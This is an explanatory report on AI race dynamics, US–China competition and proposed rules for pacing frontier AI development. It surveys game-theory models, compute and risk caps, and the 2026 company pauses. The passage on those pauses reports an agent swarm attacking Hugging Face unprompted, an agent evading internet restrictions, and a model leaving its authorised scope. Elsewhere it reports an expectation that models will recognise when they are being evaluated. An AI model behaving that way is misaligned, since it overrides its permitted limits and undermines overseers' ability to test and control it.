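When p, the danger of racing, is 0.6, a developer has to be more than 67% sure that its rival will slow down before it will slow down itself, but 25% is enough when p is 0.8. Developers' opinions about the danger matter as much as the danger itself. A developer that puts p at 0.2 will race, and a rival that knows this will race as well, even if it puts p at 0.8.

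Under these payoffs, losing is no better than a catastrophe, which favours racing. If a catastrophe counts as −1 and losing still counts as 0, racing against a restrained rival is the better choice only when p is below 0.25.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further than the prisoner's dilemma. Investors normally delay an irreversible project when a mistake would be very costly. But in the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting, and the players race however large the catastrophe they would share. The right-hand column of the table shows how this can happen. A developer whose rival will race anyway faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins in, so a worse catastrophe doesn't change its choice.

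That changes if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.4 if one developer races and 0.6 if two do, and a catastrophe has a value of −2. If its rival races, a developer can now expect −0.8 from holding back and −1 from racing, so it does better to hold back.

### Katja Grace's alternatives to the arms race

Grace used game theory to argue that AI need not be an arms race. In her arms race game, building weapons costs one unit and the better-armed side takes ten units from the other, so each side builds regardless of what the other does. In her "suicide race" game, if either side builds, it destroys everything. Neither side then has a reason to build just because its rival plans to, since building first would only bring the destruction forward.

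She placed a third game between the two, in which building brings ruin half the time. A player that builds alone gives up one unit for an even chance of gaining or losing ten, so it loses one on average. If neither player builds, neither loses anything. Each player does best to copy the other, as in the two-developer game when p is above 0.5. With Grace's payoffs, the game stops being an arms race once the chance of ruin passes 45%. She stressed that she had invented the numbers, and claimed only that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race.

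Grace also built a more detailed model in which developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one case she tried, unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent put everything into capabilities, and a developer that put everything into safety had no chance of winning. The developer still did best to go as slowly as possible, because half the benefit of one side's safety work passed to the other, and making the opponent's AI safer was worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. The advantage of going slowly disappears if rivals keep their safety research secret or ignore each other's.

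### What companies and states would need to hold back

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask what makes such coordination difficult.

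In one model, two firms' profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Advancing the technology also risks a disaster that ends all profits. When the risk is low, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does. When it is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past the point where the risk becomes that high in equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. The same is true if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

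A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can choose their speed and resume after a pause. Safety research advances steadily, and firms run a risk only while AI is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is. Faster safety research and more patient firms make keeping pace easier. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

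Information therefore helps in the newer models, because firms can use it to hold back when their rivals do. It could do harm in the race that Armstrong and his colleagues modelled, because teams could only use it to decide how many precautions to drop. Neither pair of firms in the newer models needs altruism to stop, but each firm must believe that its own profits are at risk.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The main motive for racing is the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that if this is true, a rival might attack to prevent it, a system that powerful would be harder to control, and whoever ran it could seize power at home. Secrecy wouldn't easily solve these problems,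 because rivals will keep up if they can steal the research and will have more reason to use force if they can't.

They admit that a state might still race. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. But they would hold back if an agreement that both sides could verify reduced the chance of China building it to 5%.

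*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how the size of a state's lead affects whether it races or pauses. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how bad the catastrophe would be. If states consider it bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they consider it less severe, they may need to trust each other before both will pause, or the leader may pause while the trailing state takes the opportunity to race. States that are nearly level are the most likely to race to catastrophe. The paper is a preprint, and two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The researchers argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of AI is rising. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about how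 leaders in Washington and Beijing weigh the risk.

### Technologies that people held back

Models can only show that restraint is possible, but Grace also looked for cases in which it had happened. Her essay, published by the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that she thought had substantial economic value but that people developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium and then agreed on rules that prohibited some experiments. The list also includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning.

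Grace points out that human genetic modification could make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues it, even though they have no explicit agreement to abstain. A man in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies went to prison.

She doesn't think coordination requires a world government. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it would do them no good. If advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, accurate information might achieve much of what a treaty would. Stigma can spread from one country to another, and governments that fear the same thing may write similar laws without consulting each other.

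These cases show that people don't always pursue a valuable technology as fast as they can, but they are a poor guide to when dangerous AI will arrive. Most of them involve slower adoption, or restraint in some places and not others. A country that bans fracking reduces its own gas production whatever its neighbours do. But the capability deadline arrives when the first developer succeeds, so a ban that covers nine countries out of ten may not delay it much. Nuclear non-proliferation, which Grace cites as an impressive case of coordination, has a similar problem as a precedent, because the treaties came after several states had already built the bomb.

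Money and military power also make AI harder to hold back. When governments restricted human cloning, it didn't attract the more than $700 billion a year now spent on AI, and few generals thought it would decide a war. A cloned child is also easy to identify, whereas the training run that first produces a dangerous model may look like the one before it. But AI is easier to regulate than gene editing in one respect, because training a frontier model takes large data centres and chips from a few suppliers, while a small laboratory can edit genes.

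### If America slows down and China doesn't

American opponents of a slowdown usually argue that China won't stop, and that an authoritarian government would then build the most powerful AI first. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of this outlook, identifies the two policies that follow from it: avoiding rules or voluntary limits that slow a country's own developers, and trying to slow its competitors.

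In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of what Chinese companies would do if American ones slowed down. It estimated that the Chinese companies were about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely.

The figure for today's gap comes largely from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, so its figure probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, and there is evidence that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. The analyst would add about two months to correct for this.

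The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used compute to estimate how far Chinese AI companies would trail American ones without American help. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The institute estimated that Chinese companies recover 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

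ChinaTalk calls the wider process "drafting", after the cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. It works only while someone else is ahead. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies can adopt methods American companies have already proved, without paying for the failed experiments. They can buy specialised data and training tasks more cheaply a few months after release. They also learn from research blogs and gossip, and spies may steal trade secrets or the models themselves.

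An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese companies as well, though not at once. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese ones could keep learning from the models already released. They might catch up in six or seven months at their present pace, or in about a year if they had to rely on their own work, and would then have no more advanced models to learn from.

A partial slowdown would reduce America's lead less than many people expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. On the institute's figures, four doublings of compute (a factor of 16) are worth 13 months, so American companies would lose roughly three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute, or on the use of AI to automate research, would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. A lasting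 limit on growth would reduce the lead further every year, however, so even a large lead would allow a slowdown for only a limited time.

ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if American companies tested new models for longer before releasing them. During a six-month delay, Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy, so the American lead might stay the same or grow. But capabilities would keep growing inside the American companies, so the delay would not postpone the capability deadline. Longer delays would also hide more of the companies' progress from rivals, and in Fudenberg and Koh's later model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

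The estimates have several weak points. The institute had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and based its figure partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. American companies are also getting better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and developers can still see the code a model writes even when the company hides its reasoning.

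The gap between American and Chinese models also varies by skill. Chinese companies seem to have relied on American models most heavily for agentic coding, where AI agents write and test software, and this is where they are closest to the frontier. Anthropic disclosed in September that Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Coding is also the skill that AI systems need most to automate AI research, so America's lead may be smallest in the area where a slowdown matters most.

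New American chip controls could widen the country's lead over China again. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute by renting chips in other countries and another fifth from smuggled chips. The Commerce Department has made renting Nvidia's most advanced chips much harder, and Tencent's president has said the company will train its models more slowly. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles, so smaller companies such as DeepSeek will suffer sooner.

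### How large a lead would be enough

A bigger lead over China makes a slowdown less risky for the United States, but it may not persuade Americans to accept one. In his essay on pacing, Amodei says democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she examined seemed to be based on the idea that a larger lead is always better.

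Qian attributes the reluctance to slow down more to anxiety than to evidence. People who accept that Chinese models are behind still worry about China's engineers, its data or its electricity supply, which is about twice America's. She argues that none of these would matter much during a slowdown, because China is short of advanced chips. As for engineers, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. If Americans think they need a bigger lead each time they attribute a new advantage to China, the United States will never be far enough ahead to slow down.

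Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge for cases in which the company doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to continue. But only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would pause when they were close together, which is when Roussel and colleagues find a race most likely. Companies did halt some training for a few weeks in 2026 without waiting for their rivals, so competition hasn't ruled out brief pauses.

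Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not impose a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable for what they build but also thought it important to stay ahead. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* quotes Chinese experts who regard both positions as attempts to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that American companies would keep going while asking everyone else to slow down. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in that reading, but Amodei did call for tighter chip controls on China in the same essay in which he called for pacing.

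Beijing rejects pacing but doesn't ignore the risks. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy, says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. In a July speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi Jinping called for early warning of AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

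China has slowed its own AI companies before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled on a ChinaTalk podcast that Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and gave the first approvals. The delay shows that the government can make its companies wait, but it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would give up a lead, because the regulators cared mainly about political content and China was following rather than leading.

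Grace pointed out in 2022 that the China objection gives China some power over the deadline. If China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, China could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree. Johnson's and Bessent's remarks make that agreement less certain than she supposed, and China has not yet made such a proposal.

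## Rules for slowing AI, and the delays that have happened

If a company or country gains little by slowing down alone, a useful rule has to slow several at once. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that nobody yet had the means to do this. They said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

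They wanted the ability to slow AI down but didn't say when anyone should use it. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, so everyone had to coordinate to slow the race. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

Good rules for slowing AI are hard to design because regulators have to restrict something they can observe, such as chips or training runs, as a proxy for danger. Developers may find another way to the same capability.

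### Chips and training runs

The United States already restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. To enforce these export controls, officials need to know where each chip goes and who uses it. Chinese companies get round the controls by smuggling chips and renting them abroad, and they make up some of the shortfall through distillation. Amodei wants restrictions on chips and stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also backs three bills in Congress on chip exports, thezvi reports.

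Export controls on China do little to delay the first dangerous system if an American company is going to build it. But they keep China further behind, which gives American companies more room to slow down. A government that wants to move the deadline has to restrict its own developers too.

One way to slow AI development is to cap the computation used in a training run. To enforce the cap, inspectors would need to know how many chips a data centre holds, how long they ran and what they were used for. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis of pacing rules, cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect and monitor large amounts of compute and distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for its users). A company might try to evade the cap by splitting one run across several sites and presenting each part as a separate project.

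A fixed cap on training compute would gradually become less effective, even if every company obeyed it. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and his colleagues estimated, then after two years a company could stay under the cap and still train a model that would have taken about 12 times as much compute when the cap was set. Companies can also get more out of a model after training it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that AI systems' capabilities increasingly come from the software that developers build around a model and the compute they use to run it.

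The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses "governance misspecification", which occurs when a rule relies on a measurable stand-in for the real concern and the stand-in stops working. One of its examples is training compute. A regulator could lower a cap on training compute every year to keep up with better algorithms, but it would need to know how fast they were improving, and companies guard that information closely.

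### Rules for using chips that companies already own

The AI Futures Project has listed four options for controlling the pace of a frontier AI company, and Gan describes them using the project's example figures. All four concern what happens inside the company, so they require more intrusive inspection than a count of chips.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause, during which the company stops improving its most capable models and uses all its compute to serve customers. Inspectors have to confirm that no chips are training or improving models. But a company could use the chips meant for customers to generate millions of worked solutions and save them as training data for after the pause. Gan also considers a version in which the freed chips go to safety research. Inspectors would then have to tell safety research from capability research, which is difficult when one experiment serves both.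 For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

Compute floors set minimum shares of a company's compute for particular uses. In the project's example, a company must devote at least 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Gan assumes that an unregulated company would spend half its compute on capability research, so the floors would cut that research to at most a tenth of that amount. But if the company's total compute doubled every six months, 5% of it would equal the original half after about 20 months.

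Inspectors can enforce the floors without judging how dangerous a model is, and because the company must publish its safety research, outsiders can see whether there is any. But inspectors still rely on the company's own labels, so it could describe capability work as safety work, or rent chips to a friendly start-up that counts as a customer but does the forbidden research.

A lag on research models is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. A company may sell its newest model, but its capability researchers must use one from nine months earlier. Inspectors need records of which model each research team uses. A company could get around the rule by training the old model on the new one's outputs, or by giving the new model a "safety" project whose results also help capability researchers.

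The last option is a cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors judging whether each company is within it. A company that stayed at 1% every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year. If five companies did so and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe within the year would be about 45%. A regulator could choose a much lower cap.

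A risk cap covers every route to danger, including ones that a compute rule misses, but nobody can measure the risk. Assessors would have to estimate it from tests and whatever the company showed them, so a company could choose lenient assessors or withhold awkward results. The tests may also become less informative. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects more capable models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated, and expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse.

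### Rules with a date, a threshold or a condition

Regulators must also decide when a restriction starts and ends. In the earlier example, two extra years gave researchers just enough time to finish six units of alignment work at one unit a year. If they completed only half a unit a year, they would be halfway through when a two-year pause ended, and companies could still resume.

A rule that lasts until a safeguard is ready would hold for all 12 years that the slower researchers needed. Under such a rule, nobody has to forecast the capability deadline, because developers may not build the dangerous system until the safeguard exists. This is the most direct way to let people set the deadline. But it gives great power to whoever decides that the safeguard is good enough, and investors and generals would press for early approval. Companies and governments may also refuse a pause with no end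 date. A fixed period is much easier to agree on and to check, because everyone knows when it ends.

Other rules come into force only when AI reaches a stated capability. Several companies have made such "if-then commitments", which require them to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, conceded that these commitments were often vague and had little justification. He defended them as first versions that companies could improve as they learned, because fully developed risk management might take decades. But companies can weaken such commitments just as easily, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its pledge to pause.

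Capability thresholds may also take effect too late, because developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. To stop them from creating a dangerous model, a regulator would need to predict its abilities before training or set the threshold well below the dangerous level.

### Amodei's principles for a law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wanted AI companies to slow down enough to get through what he described as the most treacherous stretch. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

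1. Companies would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, or its training and use inside the company.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
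4. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of any model that reached a set level of capability without safety and security to match.

The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. It would go considerably further than Amodei's June call for mandatory tests of whether models posed risks such as biological weapons or loss of control (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). The new principles also cover training and internal use. That matters because a company can use a model for AI research, or lose control of it, long before any customer sees it.

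The waiting period is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's lag. Kokotajlo's August estimates of coding uplift can be used to roughly estimate the effect of each. If the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months and depends only on how recent the company's model is, a 90-day wait would reduce an uplift of 2 to about 1.7, and a nine-month lag would reduce it to 1.3. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, which would reduce it only to about 1.9. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei told readers the company's wait could grow over time.

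Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. This exception is sensible because the wait is meant to give people time to study the model, but it leaves the same loophole as the longer lag. A legal wait for "much more capable" models would also need to define that phrase. Otherwise, a company could train a series of slightly better models and use each one immediately.

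In his review of the essay, thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. He thinks a company could easily produce a risk assessment that satisfied the law but revealed little. Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

Embedded evaluators might close some of these gaps. In September, Amodei described them as the key to verifying any commitment to pacing, and Anthropic adopted the idea without waiting for a law. Six METR researchers have had access to its new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi complains that the companies have not yet given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual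 property. Any law that relied on evaluators would have to specify what they may see and publish.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity score

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because this has become harder as models have improved.

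They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which Pachocki had explained eight days earlier. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. To score it, researchers take N tokens of text and record the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that did come next. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

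Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is 0.77. Its perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.15, so its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI reports its models' scores on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. According to Pachocki, OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model that scored about 0.76. If the company uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% as the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

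Large new abilities came with these small changes in score, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He expects more such surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants companies to agree on how to test such models before anyone first uses them. He also proposes a common capability limit that no developer would cross until researchers had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

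He admits four weaknesses:

- companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare;
- a score doesn't correspond to any particular task;
- it leaves out progress made after pretraining;
- nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small improvement could mean a large jump in capability.

For a pacing rule, the most serious omission is later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

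Outside researchers have other doubts about perplexity. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly be an artefact of measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Still, perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute, because it improves when a company finds a better pretraining algorithm, and a cap on compute wouldn't register that change.

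OpenAI's proposal is still an outline. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit would lie, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one didn't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had similarly found that a framework OpenAI published in June explained how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how to measure capabilities, define thresholds or set up institutions to assess models.

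### Proposals to stop superintelligence

Some people think slowing down isn't enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing that people must ban any AI too powerful for them to control.

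A more detailed plan comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025 the team drafted an international agreement to stop companies and states from building superintelligence until they could do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips and checked how their owners used them. The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

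The prohibition on research is meant to make compute caps last longer by stopping improvements in algorithms. But algorithms are ideas, so enforcing the ban would mean monitoring researchers as well as data centres. The agreement would also need far more trust between Washington and Beijing than either shows now. The MIRI team acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has benefits, and because he thinks developers can make it safe. The worry about authoritarian states would be much weaker if China joined a verifiable agreement, so thezvi would like Amodei to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

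### Law and voluntary commitments

Companies can adopt voluntary measures within days, while a law may take years. Amodei wants both to proceed at once, but Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that he calls Anthropic's own steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can end its 14-day wait at any time, whereas a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would bind both Anthropic and its rivals.

The difference between 14 days and 90 suggests how much competition limits what a company will do alone. OpenAI has the same difficulty. Altman and Brockman write that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. They would solve this through shared industry standards, whereas Amodei would give public authorities the final say.

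Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally challenging without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. A law could avoid that problem by requiring the same conduct from every company, including those that never volunteered.

Legislation has its own risks. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei, who says a great deal about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and keep smaller rivals out. Limiting the law to frontier companies would spare most small ones the cost of complying, but wouldn't stop the large ones from influencing their regulator. Amodei's answer is to keep other checks in place. He would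 let states pass stricter laws in most areas and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation.

No such federal law exists yet. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, gives no agency the power to stop a training run. Punto Informatico suggests the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more willing to pass such a law, but President Trump could veto it.

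### What companies delayed in 2026

Companies nevertheless stopped some work in 2026. The first pauses followed a security failure at OpenAI in July, when a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training, and in September it announced a broader halt after an agent evaded internet restrictions during a training run. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's delays were more deliberate, and The Straits Times reports that no incident led it to postpone pretraining.

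| Company and date | What stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by trial and reward that prepared its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent's evasion of internet restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
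| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | No new date |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Better alignment and protection against theft of the model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced in November | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse | Until its detection systems improve |

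These delays affect the capability deadline differently, because a company that only delays a release can go on improving its models internally. When Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, he thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A delayed release reduces the danger that customers will misuse a model, but it does much less to reduce the danger that the company will lose control of it.

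A delay to training can postpone the next model itself. Anthropic's postponement is of this kind, though small-scale research continues. The company says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready in January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. In the earlier arithmetic, the postponement could lengthen T and the transfers could raise r. The transfers may matter more, since six weeks is short compared with the several years left before the deadline.

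Before the essay appeared, Anthropic had disclosed in its October stock market prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model from theft, Freedom Bunker reports. Sceptics suspect that the company simply missed its schedule and presented this as restraint. Neither the prospectus nor the essay can prove what Anthropic would have done if it had been ready to start on time.

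Even a real delay at one company may not slow the frontier. Suppose Anthropic is a month ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six weeks while the rival carries on as before. The rival reaches the next level of capability two weeks before Anthropic, so the frontier is delayed by one month. In general, the frontier is delayed by the length of the company's pause or its lead, whichever is shorter. If Anthropic isn't in the lead, the frontier isn't delayed at all. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

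Nobody has yet delayed frontier AI development as a whole. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC.

### Whether progress has slowed

The most recent measurements show no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI's perplexity scores, published on 22 November, improved much faster in 2026 than before. thezvi describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and another gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. METR's findings on Anthropic also point to faster progress.

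It is too early to conclude from this that the pauses had no effect, because companies trained many of the models in these data before they paused anything. A model whose pretraining begins in January 2027 will probably not appear in public rankings until several months later.

The effect may also be too small to detect. In the earlier illustration, a 16-hour time horizon doubles every four months. If a company had stopped all progress for six weeks, its horizon would be 12.6 hours instead of 16, or about a fifth shorter. Measurements of AI progress are rarely precise enough to reveal a difference of that size. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent pace, for example, differed by far more than that depending on the method.

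An index also cannot show how fast AI would have advanced without the pauses. If AI research was speeding up for other reasons, the curve could have grown steeper even if a delay worked as intended. Conversely, if companies kept their best models to themselves, public rankings could flatten even if those models were improving as fast as ever.

Company records would be better evidence because they show when a training run stopped and restarted, and what the company did with its chips and researchers in the meantime. Embedded evaluators could check those records at every frontier company and find out whether a pause at one had delayed the others or merely let them catch up.

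## What extra time is worth

If a pause delays the whole frontier, its value depends on how people use the extra time and what they lose by waiting. With a fixed date, the question is whether researchers can finish first, as in the earlier calculation with six units of work and four years. If people can move the date, they also have to decide how long to wait. Waiting until every alignment problem is solved could take decades, and other things can go wrong in that time.

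### A rule for waiting

Suppose a single authority decides when to launch a powerful AI. Let R be the probability that the launch causes a catastrophe. While the authority waits, safety research lowers R at a rate of k a year. But each year of waiting also carries a probability h that some other catastrophe comes first, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a launch by a reckless rival.

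If the authority waits t years, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−h × t) × (1 − R).

A little more waiting lowers the launch risk at a rate of kR a year. It also exposes the world to the hazard h, which matters only in the cases where the launch would have gone well, and those have a probability of 1 − R. So the authority should keep waiting while

kR > h(1 − R).

As R falls, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The best time to launch is when the two sides are equal, at R = h/(h + k). The table shows the result if R starts at 20% and h is 1% a year.

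| Rate of safety progress (k) | Best wait | Launch risk after the wait | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | None | 20% | 80% |
| 10% a year | 7.9 years | 9% | 84% |
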